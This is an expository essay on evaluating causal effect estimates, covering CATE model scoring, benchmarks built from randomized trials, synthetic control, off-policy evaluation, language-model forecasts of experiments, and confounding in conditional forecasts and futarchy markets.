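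Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, measured this bias on simulated data, where they knew which of ten candidate models was best. They recorded which model each scoring method selected when it missed the best one. Some methods fitted a new effect model to held-out data and selected the candidate that agreed with it most. Those that relied on linear regression tended to select linear models, and those that relied on boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) tended to select tree models. The doubly robust loss and the R-loss showed less of this bias and did best overall, though neither was best in every setting.

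Scoring models on how well they predict observed outcomes would be simpler, but it can favor the model with the worse effect estimate. Suppose one model predicts a recovery rate 1 percentage point too high with the drug and 1 point too low without it, so its estimate of the drug's effect is off by 2 points. Another model predicts both rates 10 points too high, so its errors cancel and its estimate of the effect is exactly right. The first model would still score far better on observed outcomes, because its predicted rates are closer to the true ones.

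### Right order, wrong size

Squared error does not distinguish a model that exaggerates every effect from one that picks out the wrong people. A calibration test checks the sizes of the predicted effects. The overseer sorts the held-out participants by predicted effect, divides them into groups, and compares each group's average prediction with the actual difference in average outcome between its treated and untreated members. The model that predicts 0.4 and 0 would fail, because the actual difference in the 0.4 group would be only 0.2. A model that predicts 0.1 for everyone would pass, but it would not help a doctor decide whom to treat.

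*Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (2026) applies the same idea to models trained on non-randomized records. It groups trial participants by their estimated probability of getting the treatment outside the trial (their propensity) and compares the model's predictions with the trial's average effect in each group. It also looks for signs of unrecorded confounders.

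Ranking measures check the order instead. The best known is the Qini index, which companies use to decide which customers should get an advertisement or a discount. Suppose there is only enough of the drug for a fraction u of patients, and the doctor treats those with the highest predicted effects. The gain over treating the same number of patients at random is

u × (average effect among those treated − average effect among everyone),

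and the Qini index is the area under this curve as u goes from 0 to 1. A trial supplies both averages. In the example, treating the younger half gives 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.05, and the index is 0.025. That is the highest possible value, and the model that predicts 0.4 and 0 achieves it, as does the model that is exactly right. Predicting the same effect for everyone gives 0.

The Qini index depends only on the order of the predictions, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it. A model that predicted 0.9 and 0.7 would also achieve the maximum, even though it would greatly overstate the benefit for people the drug does not help. The index is useful for deciding who should get a fixed number of doses, but it is a poor guide to whether the older patients should take the drug at all.

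This kind of error occurs in practice. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a Windows feature that Microsoft turned on for a random set of computers and that other users could turn on themselves. They could therefore compare estimates from voluntary users with experimental ones, much as LaLonde did for job training in 1986. They used a doubly robust score to test whether the feature affected some computers more than others. For a general measure of performance, no model did better than assuming the same effect on every computer. For the outcome the feature targeted, every model did modestly better. The voluntary data led to the same two conclusions.

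They then split the computers into groups by predicted effect on the targeted outcome. The voluntary data put the groups in the right order but got the sizes of the effects wrong. In the group with the largest effect, the experiment showed a change of −0.46 and the voluntary data −0.56. In the group with the smallest, the figures were −0.23 and −0.41. Young and Dillon suspect that a confounder Microsoft had not recorded caused the errors. The estimates would be useful for choosing which computers should get the feature first, but would badly mislead anyone weighing its benefit against its cost.

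### Turning a trial into a biased study

Most people who need effect estimates have only records of treatments that people chose for themselves, so it would help to know how well CATE models learn from such records. Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2020) describe a test called observational sampling in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*. Researchers selectively delete participants from a randomized trial's data so that treatment depends on people's characteristics, as it would in ordinary records. They then run the method on the remaining, biased data and compare its estimates with the trial's. *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* (2023) later introduced a way to delete participants that has theoretical guarantees.

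Gentzel and colleagues developed the approach for average effects, and Yu and Sun extended it to CATE models. Yu and Sun set aside a random part of each trial for scoring. From the rest, they kept each person with a probability that depended on the person's treatment and characteristics. For example, if a trial assigned treatment by coin toss and they kept 90 percent of older treated patients but 30 percent of older untreated ones, about three-quarters of the older patients in the resulting sample would be treated. They trained the models on this biased sample and scored them on the part they had set aside, using the doubly robust version of their score.

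Yu and Sun ran 16 models on data from 12 randomized experiments. Four of these were a trial of aspirin for stroke with about 19,000 patients, an advertising experiment with almost 14 million web users, an email campaign, and an offer of payment plans to credit card customers in Brazil. The other eight were wording experiments in the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, each with about 52,000 respondents. Yu and Sun varied the size of the training sample from 1,000 to 8,000, the share of people treated from 10 to 90 percent, and the complexity of the rule for deleting people. With 100 random draws of each of the 36 resulting settings, the 12 experiments yielded 43,200 datasets.

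Of the fitted models, 62 percent had a larger error than predicting zero effect for everyone. Chance in the scoring probably doesn't explain this, since 94 percent of these failures were statistically significant. In 25,440 datasets, a model that assumed the same effect for everyone had a smaller error than predicting zero, but only 20 percent of the estimates in those datasets improved on that model. In 4 percent of datasets, none of the 16 models did better than predicting zero.

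The table shows some of the models' results on the datasets where at least one did:

| Model | Had the lowest error | Did worse than predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| S-learner with boosted trees | 25.5% | 6.3% |
| S-learner with linear regression | 12.9% | 31.2% |
| DragonNet, a neural network | 12.1% | 43.8% |
| R-learner with linear regression | 6.2% | 61.2% |
| Doubly robust learner with linear regression | 6.1% | 59.2% |
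| Causal forest | 0.5% | 76.0% |

An S-learner, one of the simplest methods, fits a single model that predicts the outcome with the treatment as an input, then compares the model's predictions with the treatment switched on and off. The R-learner, the doubly robust learner and the causal forest belong to a family designed so that small errors in the estimated propensities and outcomes have little effect on the final estimate. That family won only 30 percent of the time, even though the scoring used the same kind of loss as the doubly robust learner.

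### How far the result generalizes

Predicting zero is hard to beat when effects are small and data are scarce, so a poor result does not necessarily mean a bad method. Suppose the drug in the earlier example raised younger patients' chance of recovery by 0.02 instead of 0.2. Predicting zero would give a squared error of only 0.0002. Estimating the effect in each age group from 1,000 patients would give a squared error of about 0.002, ten times as large, even in a perfectly run trial with no confounding. This may explain much of the S-learner's success. Curth and van der Schaar point out that it tends to shrink differences between people's effects, which helps when the true differences are tiny. More data also helped some of the other methods. On the advertising experiment, an R-learner's share of wins rose from 7 to 26 percent as the training sample grew from 1,000 to 8,000.

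The 43,200 datasets also have limited variety, because they are all resamples of 12 experiments, eight of which are wording experiments from one survey. Yu and Sun prove that a model that outperforms another in one population will also do so in a new one if its lead is large enough compared with the difference between the populations. But that difference depends partly on the treatment's effects in the new population, which are what people wanted the model to estimate.

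The benchmark was too easy in one respect, because Yu and Sun deleted people only on the basis of recorded characteristics, so the models had access to every confounder. Real records seldom include every confounder, and Young and Dillon's voluntary users show what can happen when they don't.

Two later studies had similar results. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared 19 methods, and an S-learner with boosted trees ranked best on real data by measures such as the Qini index. This study overlaps with the earlier one, since both used the email campaign. *ICare-DT* (2026) simulates intensive-care patients, so the true effects are known. None of 16 standard methods beat predicting zero in situations that the treatments in the training data did not cover, even though the score ignored constant errors. Because the effects are simulated, this is weaker evidence about real patients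 than a trial would be.

### Why simulated benchmarks mislead

Yu and Sun did not expect these results, because most of the methods had done well in published tests. Those tests usually start with real people's characteristics and use a formula to invent both outcomes for each person. The true effects are then known exactly, but the formula determines what they are.

The most popular of these benchmarks, IHDP, comes from a 2011 paper by Jennifer Hill. It uses records of 747 premature infants from a real experiment, the Infant Health and Development Program. Hill removed the treated children of nonwhite mothers to create an imbalance between the groups. The outcome without treatment is an exponential function of the child's characteristics, and the outcome with treatment is a linear one. Hill designed the formulas to compare methods, not to mimic a real response to treatment.

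*Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021) examines why a neural network called TARNet beat causal forests so easily on this benchmark. One reason is that the effect is the difference between a straight line and an exponential curve, so it is as complicated as the outcomes. That favours methods like TARNet that predict both outcomes and subtract, over methods like causal forests that estimate the effect directly. Forests also have trouble following the steep end of an exponential curve. The spread of the effects also ranges from 0.04 to 51.5 across the benchmark's 100 versions, so a few extreme versions dominate the average error.

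They then changed the formula slightly, adding the untreated outcome to the treated one so that the effect became a simple linear function. With the same methods and the same infants, almost all of the results reversed, and the causal forest performed best throughout.

Panagopoulos shows how this can mislead someone choosing a model. Across the simulated benchmarks, DragonNet had the lowest error on the true effects. On the same data, it came about 12th of 19 methods by the Qini index and 13th by the average effect among the 20 percent of people it ranked highest. Some disagreement is natural because these measures ignore errors that are the same for everyone. But even when Panagopoulos applied the same observable measures to both simulated and real data, the rankings did not carry over from one to the other.

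### Pretrained models and a known effect of zero

The problem is more serious for causal foundation models. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) defines these as neural networks that can estimate effects in a new dataset without further training. They learn from simulations, because only simulations come with the right answers. *CausalPFN* (2025), for example, learned from a large library of simulated datasets without hidden confounding. It had the best average results on IHDP and two other standard benchmarks, but was only competitive on real marketing data. A good result on a simulated benchmark may mainly show that the benchmark resembles the model's training simulations.

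Testing on real data can also change which version of a model looks better. *TabPFN-3* (2026) presents a network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, which researchers can use inside an S-learner or similar method. The network did slightly worse than its predecessor on a simulated benchmark, but substantially better by the Qini index on larger sets of real marketing data.

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, found a way to test such models on real outcomes with known effects. They used outcomes measured before treatment began in three randomized trials. In a trial of HIV drugs, the outcome was the patients' count of a type of immune cell at the start. In two trials of bonuses for unemployed people who found work, in Pennsylvania and Illinois, it was their earlier earnings. A treatment cannot change the past, so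 its effect on these outcomes is zero for every person, and any effect a model reports is an error. This is a rare case in which researchers know individual effects and not just averages.

The table gives the mean squared error of five methods on these trials. The last column comes from another test in the same paper, which used nonzero effects from a simulation based on job-training data. That column has a different scale, so errors can be compared only within a column.

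| Method | HIV trial | Pennsylvania | Illinois | Simulated job training (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner using TabPFN | 0.0008 | 0.0015 | 0.0062 | 415 |
| CausalFM (pretrained) | 0.0053 | 0.0023 | 0.0016 | 423 |
| CausalPFN (pretrained) | 0.0146 | 0.0166 | 0.0051 | 44 |
| Do-PFN (pretrained) | 0.0203 | 0.0177 | 0.1249 | 373 |
| CFRNet (neural network) | 0.0660 | 0.1094 | 0.0167 | 18 |

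No method was best on every test. Do-PFN, also trained on simulated data (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *Do-PFN*), estimated large effects in Illinois where there were none. CFRNet had by far the lowest error of the five methods on the job training simulation but the highest on two of the three real trials. The S-learner and CausalFM did well on the real trials but very badly on the simulation.

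The likely reason is that a test with a true effect of zero favors predictions near zero. It catches models that predict effects where there are none, but a model that always predicted zero would get a perfect score. An overseer can detect such a model by also scoring it on a trial where the treatment worked and helped some people more than others. Under Yu and Sun's method, where lower scores are better, it would score exactly 0 on that trial, and any model that had learned something useful about the effect would score below 0.

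## Estimating what an untried policy would have done

A policy can be new even if all its actions have been tried before. Suppose an employment office has always sent some claimants to a job coach and the rest to a website, and wants to know what would happen if it sent everyone to the coach. It already has records of how the coached claimants fared. Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of one decision rule from decisions made under another. An overseer can use it to check an AI system's prediction about the new rule before anyone adopts it.

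### Reusing past decisions

Suppose the office assigned claimants at random, sending 90 percent to the website (A) and 10 percent to the coach (B). Out of 1,000 claimants, 100 saw the coach, and 40 of those found work. The new policy always chooses B, so each coached claimant counts ten times and the other 900 get zero weight. The estimated share who would find work under the new policy is 40 × 10 / 1,000, or 40 percent.

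In general, the office multiplies each recorded outcome by

(probability that the new policy would choose the action taken) / (probability that the old policy chose it)

and averages the results over all claimants. Statisticians call this importance weighting. If the new policy tossed a coin instead, each coached claimant would count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each of the others 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times.

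The weights matter most when the old policy favored certain people. Suppose the office had 1,000 recently unemployed claimants and coached half of them, and 1,000 long-term unemployed claimants and coached a tenth. In the first group, 300 of the 500 coached claimants found work, and in the second, 20 of the 100 did. The success rate among all coached claimants is 53 percent, which is too high an estimate for everyone because most of those coached belonged to the group with better prospects. Counting the first group's successes twice and the second group's ten times gives (600 + 200) / 2,000, or 40 percent, which is the success rate to expect if the office coached everyone.

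Large weights make the estimate noisy. In the first example its standard error is about 6 percentage points. If the office had coached only 1 percent of claimants, the estimate would depend on about ten people, each counted a hundred times, and the standard error would be about 20 points. If the office had never coached anyone, the formula would divide by zero, and data from any number of website users could not show what the coach would have done.

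The doubly robust version starts with a model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct them, much like the doubly robust loss for effect estimates. Suppose a model predicts that half of all claimants would find work if they had a coach. That implies 50 of the 100 who had one would find work, but only 40 did. Each of the 100 has a weight of ten, so the shortfall of 10 becomes 100 out of 1,000 claimants, which lowers the estimate by 10 points, to 40 percent again. If the office never coached anyone over 60, it would have no outcomes with which to correct the model's predictions for that group.

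Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, set out the two usual assumptions behind such estimates. The first, overlap, is that every kind of person had some chance of receiving each treatment. The second, unconfoundedness, is that the recorded characteristics account for all confounding. Both hold if a computer assigns claimants at random. Unconfoundedness fails if a caseworker sends the most motivated claimants to the coach without recording their motivation.

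Cai and colleagues prove that an average effect can sometimes be identified without these assumptions, but others have to replace them. If the office coached everyone under 25 and nobody older, a researcher could plot the coached claimants' success against age and extend the curve past 25. The estimate would depend on the shape the researcher assumed for the curve.

### Building a substitute country

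The health ministry has no such record, because one country made vaccination compulsory once. It can use synthetic control, which constructs the missing outcome from countries without a mandate. Nassiri, Bayati and Cooprider (2025), in *Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting*, trace the method to work by Abadie and Gardeazabal in 2003. It goes as follows:

1. Collect monthly deaths, over a long period before the mandate, for the country and for a pool of "donor" countries. Leave out any donor that had its own mandate or that this one could have affected, such as a neighbor with many cross-border commuters.
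2. Find weights for the donors, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, so that the donors' weighted average follows the country's deaths as closely as possible.
3. Keep the weights fixed and compute the same average for the months after the mandate. This is the estimate of deaths without it.
4. Subtract that estimate from the actual deaths.

Here is an invented example, in monthly deaths per million. Real studies fit the weights to many months, not one.

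| Country | Weight | Before the mandate | After the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor P | 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| Donor Q | 0.3 | 60 | 70 |
| Donor R | 0.2 | 90 | 80 |
| Weighted average | | 56 | 62 |
| Country with the mandate | | 56 | 47 |

The researcher estimates that the mandate prevented 15 deaths per million each month. To judge whether a gap of 15 could be due to chance, the researcher repeats the procedure for each donor as if it had introduced a mandate on the same date. Any gap in these placebo tests is an error. Suppose there are 19 donors and the country with the mandate has the largest gap of the 20. If the mandate did nothing and every country were equally likely to come first, this would happen one time in 20. With so few donors, the test can't provide stronger evidence than that. Countries that the method fitted badly before the mandate date also tend to have large gaps afterwards,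 so researchers often divide each country's later gap by its earlier one before ranking them.

Another placebo test changes the date. The researcher pretends that the mandate began two years before it did, fits the weights to the data from before that false date, and looks for a gap in the two years that follow. If a gap of 15 appears, the method can produce gaps that large without a mandate.

A close fit before the policy shows that the donors' average moved with the country through past winters and epidemics, but it doesn't rule out other changes when the mandate began. If the government opened new hospitals that month, the estimate includes their effect. With many donors and few months, a close fit may also be luck. Even a fit that lasted for years can fail if the donors are very unlike the country. A mixture of a very young population and a very old one might match a middle-aged one until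 a disease arrives that kills mainly the old.

Nassiri and colleagues tested methods of this kind on six large experiments at technology companies, where a randomized control group showed what would have happened without the treatment. First restricting the donors to close matches made the predictions about 10 percent more accurate. Some methods still biased the estimated effects, because they reduce noise by adding a little bias, and the researchers had to correct for this separately.

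The substitute can also be a model trained on past cases, which is closer to how people would use an AI system. Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* with the example of proton therapy for head and neck cancer, using synthetic data based on a Dutch hospital. They fit a model to 750 patients who received the older photon therapy, then use it to predict how 93 proton patients would have fared with photons. Six months later, 25 percent of the proton patients had trouble swallowing, while the model predicted 47 percent had they received photons.

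The estimated benefit of 22 points is right only if the old relationships still hold. If doctors had become better at planning photon doses, some of the estimated benefit would be due to that improvement rather than to proton therapy. The example also includes 207 patients who still received photons after proton therapy arrived. Comparing the model's predictions with their outcomes could reveal such a change, although Meijerink and colleagues call the conditions for the method largely untestable.

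### Comparisons with experiments

The economist Robert LaLonde tested non-experimental methods in 1986 by trying to reproduce the results of an experiment. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe his study and reanalyze its data. In the experiment, an American program gave up to 12 months of training to a random half of a group with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners and school dropouts. The training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

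LaLonde replaced the entire control group with people from two national surveys, whereas observational sampling deletes participants. The men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the men in the experiment. The standard methods of the time then gave widely varying estimates, many large and negative. Testing how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the ones that agreed with the experiment.

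In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba got much closer to the experimental result by comparing the trainees only with surveyed men who resembled them. They used a subset of the men in the experiment, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. Imbens and Xu applied ten modern methods to the same subset. Several estimates came close to $1,794 when the comparison men came from one survey, but the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 when they came from the other.

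Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test on earnings in 1975, before the training began, when its true effect was zero. Every method that relied on survey data produced a large negative estimate, so the trainees differed from the surveyed men in ways the methods had not adjusted for. The close agreement with the first survey may therefore have given researchers false confidence. Imbens and Xu contrast this with a study of lottery winners that had six years of earlier earnings for each person and passed its placebo tests.

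Drug studies have come closer to experimental results, at least under favorable conditions. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reported the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, which tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the team registered a plan in advance and found patients who met the entry criteria and had just started one of the drugs. It then matched the two groups so that they were similar on more than 100 characteristics.

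Most results were hazard ratios, which are roughly the rate of bad outcomes on one drug divided by the rate on the other. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the ratio was 0.87. The claims data gave 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after. Across the trials, the correlation between the claims results and the trial results was 0.82. The team also completed two emulations before the trial results came out. The emulations gave ratios of 0.91 and 1.35, and the trials gave 0.98 and 1.28, though the second trial was too imprecise to test the estimate strictly.

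The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that claims data could imitate closely and 0.53 for the rest, but the team decided how to divide them only afterwards. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, attribute most of the disagreement to three features of certain trials: treatment began in hospital, patients had to stop an existing drug, or the new drug took a long time to work. The trial and the claims study then partly answer different questions, so they can disagree even without confounding. This explanation is tentative because the analysis covered only 29 trials.

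RCT-DUPLICATE was closer to a best case than a typical one because its team chose trials that seemed feasible to reproduce. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 pairs of trials and emulations, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs with the most similar designs.

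In advertising, estimates were much worse despite richer data. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 experiments at Facebook and more than 5,000 recorded features of each user. (Moakler worked for Facebook's parent company, and the other two worked there part-time.) In the median experiment, the advertisement raised outcomes such as purchases by 5 percent. The median estimate of this effect was 24 percent with a doubly robust machine-learning method and 64 percent with propensity matching. Facebook's system shows advertisements to the people it expects to respond, so those who see one would often have bought more anyway, and the recorded features were not enough to correct for this.

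### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Without an experiment, a researcher can't rule out an unrecorded confounder but can calculate how strong it would have to be. This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose people who take a drug have twice as many heart attacks as similar people who do not, and the researcher has no data on smoking. If 60 percent of the users smoke but only 10 percent of the others do, and smoking quadruples the risk, then a harmless drug would appear to multiply the risk by

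(0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) = 2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2.

Smoking could therefore explain the whole result. More generally, for an observed risk ratio RR above 1, statisticians calculate the E-value:

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a ratio of 2, this is 3.4. After adjusting for the recorded characteristics, a confounder could explain the result if it multiplied the risk by 3.4 and was 3.4 times as common among users. If one of those links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

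The researcher can compare this E-value with the effects of known causes of the disease. If the strongest recorded risk factor only doubles the risk, a hidden one that multiplies it by 3.4 seems unlikely. For a ratio of 1.2, the E-value is only 1.7, and confounders of that strength are common. The LEADER emulation, which used insurance claims, shows how large the bias can be. Matching moved the ratio from 0.57 to 0.82, and a bias of that size would make a drug with no effect appear to prevent 30 percent of bad outcomes.

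The E-value covers only confounding. A result with a high E-value can still be wrong because the records measure the outcome badly or the study compares the wrong treatments.

### When people react to the rules

The methods described so far assume that people will respond to a policy as they did in the past. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this assumption often fails, because people act partly on what they expect the government to do, and a new policy changes their expectations.

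Suppose a government surprised firms with a tax credit for new machines in each of the last three recessions, and investment rose every time. It is now considering granting the credit automatically in every recession. Once firms know the rule, they may stop buying machines when a recession looks likely and wait for the credit, which could make the recession worse. The old data contain no such delays, because no firm had reason to expect a credit.

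When the employment office coached one claimant in ten, some of those coached may have found work by beating uncoached claimants to the same vacancies. If everyone has a coach, that advantage disappears, and fewer than 40 percent may find work. Importance weighting can't detect this, because nobody in the records looked for work in a town where everyone had a coach.

Lucas's remedy was to model the goals and constraints behind people's choices, which should stay the same when the rules change, and then work out what people would do under the new rules. This can give an answer for a policy nobody has tried. But several models may fit the past equally well and still predict different results for the new policy. Coaching everyone in a few randomly chosen towns would reveal the competition for local jobs. It would be less informative about a permanent national policy, because people may behave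 differently if they expect a policy to last.

### Predictions from language models

A language model can predict a policy's effect directly from a description. Researchers can score these predictions if someone later runs the experiment. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans for economics studies, nearly all randomized, and asked them to predict results that became public only after the models' training data ended.

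The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome to make different outcomes comparable. The model's median error was 0.053. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Some of that error is noise in the studies. After subtracting the noise where it was known, the model's mean squared error was 0.015, compared with 0.038 for predicting zero.

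The models' stated uncertainty was also about right. For five of the six models tested, between 75 and 83 percent of results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80 percent. This makes the predictions more useful, because an overseer can give less weight to those with wide ranges. But the questions may have been easier than average. Only about a tenth of Vivalt's initial 14,103 questions passed all the checks, and studies with detailed plans may be more predictable than others.

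Other researchers have language models play the participants and then compare the simulated groups. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues did this with GPT-4 for 469 effects from 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but were generally too large.

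Simulated participants did worse at predicting the results of two field trials of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and four smaller open models. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held out for testing. After training on related studies, the four open models predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2, but its training data may have included the published result.

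Batistoni and colleagues then trained the open models on a fifth of each trial's participants. The models now predicted vaccination rates well, but their estimates of the payment's effect ranged from 1.6 to 2.8 points. The effect in the small training sample happened to be 1.6 points, and the models had mostly reproduced it. Across both trials, the models' errors were no larger than chance could explain, but the same was true of the errors from predicting no effect.

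This is weak evidence about the best current systems because it covers only eight effects and older models. But it does show that a simulator can match how people behave without learning how a policy changes their behavior. The same caution applies to *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model on data from 210 experiments. In new studies, the model's answers were 26 percent closer to the distribution of human responses than the untrained version's, but that doesn't measure how well it predicts effects.

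Predicting who benefits may be harder than predicting the average effect. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

Language models can estimate some effects that can never be checked against a measurement. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT answers a survey as a person with given characteristics, once with information about the economy and once without it. The paper treats the difference as that person's individual treatment effect and presents this as an advantage over studies of real people. But both answers come from the model, and a survey experiment could test only the average difference.

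The ministry's mandate has both kinds of effect. Researchers can randomize payments and reminders, and if a model predicts those results well, there is some reason to trust its estimates of how many more people a policy would get vaccinated. But the number of deaths without the mandate, which nobody can observe, also depends on how infection spreads through a whole population and how the public reacts to compulsion. A good record on payments and reminders is little evidence that the model can predict either.

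## Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

The health ministry could replace its unanswerable question with two that look easier, asking how many people will die if the mandate passes and how many will die if it does not. Parliament will vote one way or the other, so one of the two forecasts will eventually be scored. But even when both forecasts are perfect, the difference between them can have the opposite sign from the mandate's effect.

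### A mandate that saves lives and looks deadly

Suppose a severe and a mild epidemic are equally likely, and the government finds out which one it faces before it votes.

| | Severe epidemic | Mild epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 450,000 | 180,000 |
| Chance that the mandate passes | 90% | 10% |

The mandate saves 50,000 lives in one case and 20,000 in the other, or 35,000 on average. A forecaster who does not yet know which epidemic is coming reasons that if the mandate passes, the epidemic is probably severe. The forecasts are therefore

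- if it passes: 0.9 × 450,000 + 0.1 × 180,000 = 423,000
- if it does not: 0.1 × 500,000 + 0.9 × 200,000 = 230,000

Over many such epidemics, deaths would average exactly the numbers forecast, 423,000 with a mandate and 230,000 without one. A minister who subtracted one from the other would conclude that the mandate kills 193,000 people. In fact, the epidemics that lead to mandates are worse to begin with and would have killed 470,000 people on average without them. The mandate lowers that to 423,000. This is ordinary confounding, except that it affects a forecast instead of old records.

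In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) make the same point about mask mandates. They suggest asking what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with everything else unchanged at that moment. In this example, the right answers would be 315,000 with the mandate and 350,000 without it. But governments consider how bad an epidemic is when deciding whether to impose a mandate, so no outcome will settle those questions. Karger and colleagues therefore score forecasters against one another instead.

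An AI developer could easily make this mistake in training. A reward for accurate forecasts of deaths "if the mandate passes" would be anchored, and it would teach a model to answer 423,000 and 230,000. Those forecasts would be correct, but they wouldn't answer the minister's question. The error disappears if the model already knows which epidemic is coming, because its forecasts for a severe one would be 450,000 and 500,000. The bias comes from information that the government will have when it votes but the forecaster doesn't have yet.

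### Governing by markets

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts to make decisions. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of a Tesla board that is thinking of firing Elon Musk. The board opens two markets in which people bet on the share price six months from now. Bets in the first market count only if the board fires Musk, and bets in the second count only if he stays. People get their money back if their bets don't count. If the price is higher in the first market, the board fires him.

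Hanson extended this to a form of government called futarchy, in which politicians define a measure of national welfare and markets determine which policies to adopt. Some cryptocurrency projects use versions of it.

The slides for Hanson's *Conditional Markets* use a decision about moving troops to show how to get conditional forecasts from prices. Suppose one contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the troops move, and another costs 10 cents and pays $1 if they move and war follows. Traders then put the chance of war if the troops move at 10/40, or 25 percent. The same calculation with contracts on the troops staying gives the chance of war in that case, and the two can be compared.

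The slides also list "decision selection bias", Hanson's name for what happened with the mandate, as a potential problem. The blog post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* described it in general terms in 2015, but the problem got little attention until Dynomight and Hanson argued about it in 2025.

### Whether the flaw is fatal

Dynomight supposes that Musk is a slightly poor chief executive of Tesla, so replacing him would raise the share price a little. In the example, the chair of the board is also rumored to hate him. If she fires him, the rumor is probably true, and she may then damage Tesla to destroy his wealth. Traders would therefore expect a lower price if he is fired, even though firing him would help.

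Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that committing the board to follow the prices, whatever the chair wants, would not solve this. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. People bet on heads for each coin. The organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. B is the better bet, even though A is more likely to land heads. If somebody discovers that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. If it always lands heads, they will win.

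Bolton Bailey ran this as an experiment, revealing the truth about coin B a day before the markets closed. Until then, people bid far more for B than for A, as Dynomight had predicted.

Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only if new information arrives after people set the prices and before somebody decides. When the coin markets closed, everyone knew what B was and the prices were right. So the board should announce when it will decide, use the prices from just before the decision, and let insiders trade so that the prices reflect what they know.

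Dynomight then proposed a version in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer closes the markets and an equal chance that the truth about B comes out. A fair price for B before the truth is out is the chance that the organizer flips it and it lands heads, divided by the chance that the organizer flips it at all:

0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74.

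That is well above A's price of 0.60, so the organizer will flip the worse coin whenever the markets close first. With these numbers, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only 1 percentage point. But B would still have the higher price, about 62 cents, if it had only a 45 percent chance of being the coin that always lands heads. Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased. He proposes holding a separate market before each possible decision time, with waiting as a third option.

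Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't solve the problem in general. Two traders might agree about everything that happens when the bets stand, and disagree only about what the policy would have done in the cases where the organizer refunds the bets. They should bid the same amount under any payout rule, even though they disagree about how well the policy would work.

Hanson needs most markets to be unbiased, not all of them. In Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias*, traders know roughly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while the board knows exactly. In the worst case, following the prices would mean keeping a chief executive the board should dismiss. Hanson tries many other relationships between the two values and finds that the problem is "rare overall".

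A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that markets can create the bias by themselves. Suppose somebody proposes wasting half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe such a proposal could succeed only in a strong economy, they will expect higher national welfare if it passes, and so it passes. Letting insiders trade would not help, because the hidden information is what the other traders believe about the economy.

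This argument works only if approval reveals something the final prices did not. Hanson would say traders have already put what they know into those prices. The essay's mathematical model assumes a link between approval and a strong economy instead of deriving one from how people trade, so it does not show that approval reveals anything more. Its field evidence comes from Ford, where employees bet on whether customers would like a car feature if the company tested it. They were much too optimistic about the low-priced features, perhaps because they took a decision to test one as a sign that it was good. But Ford never showed some of these features to customers, and it may have canceled those bets, so the prices are hard to interpret.

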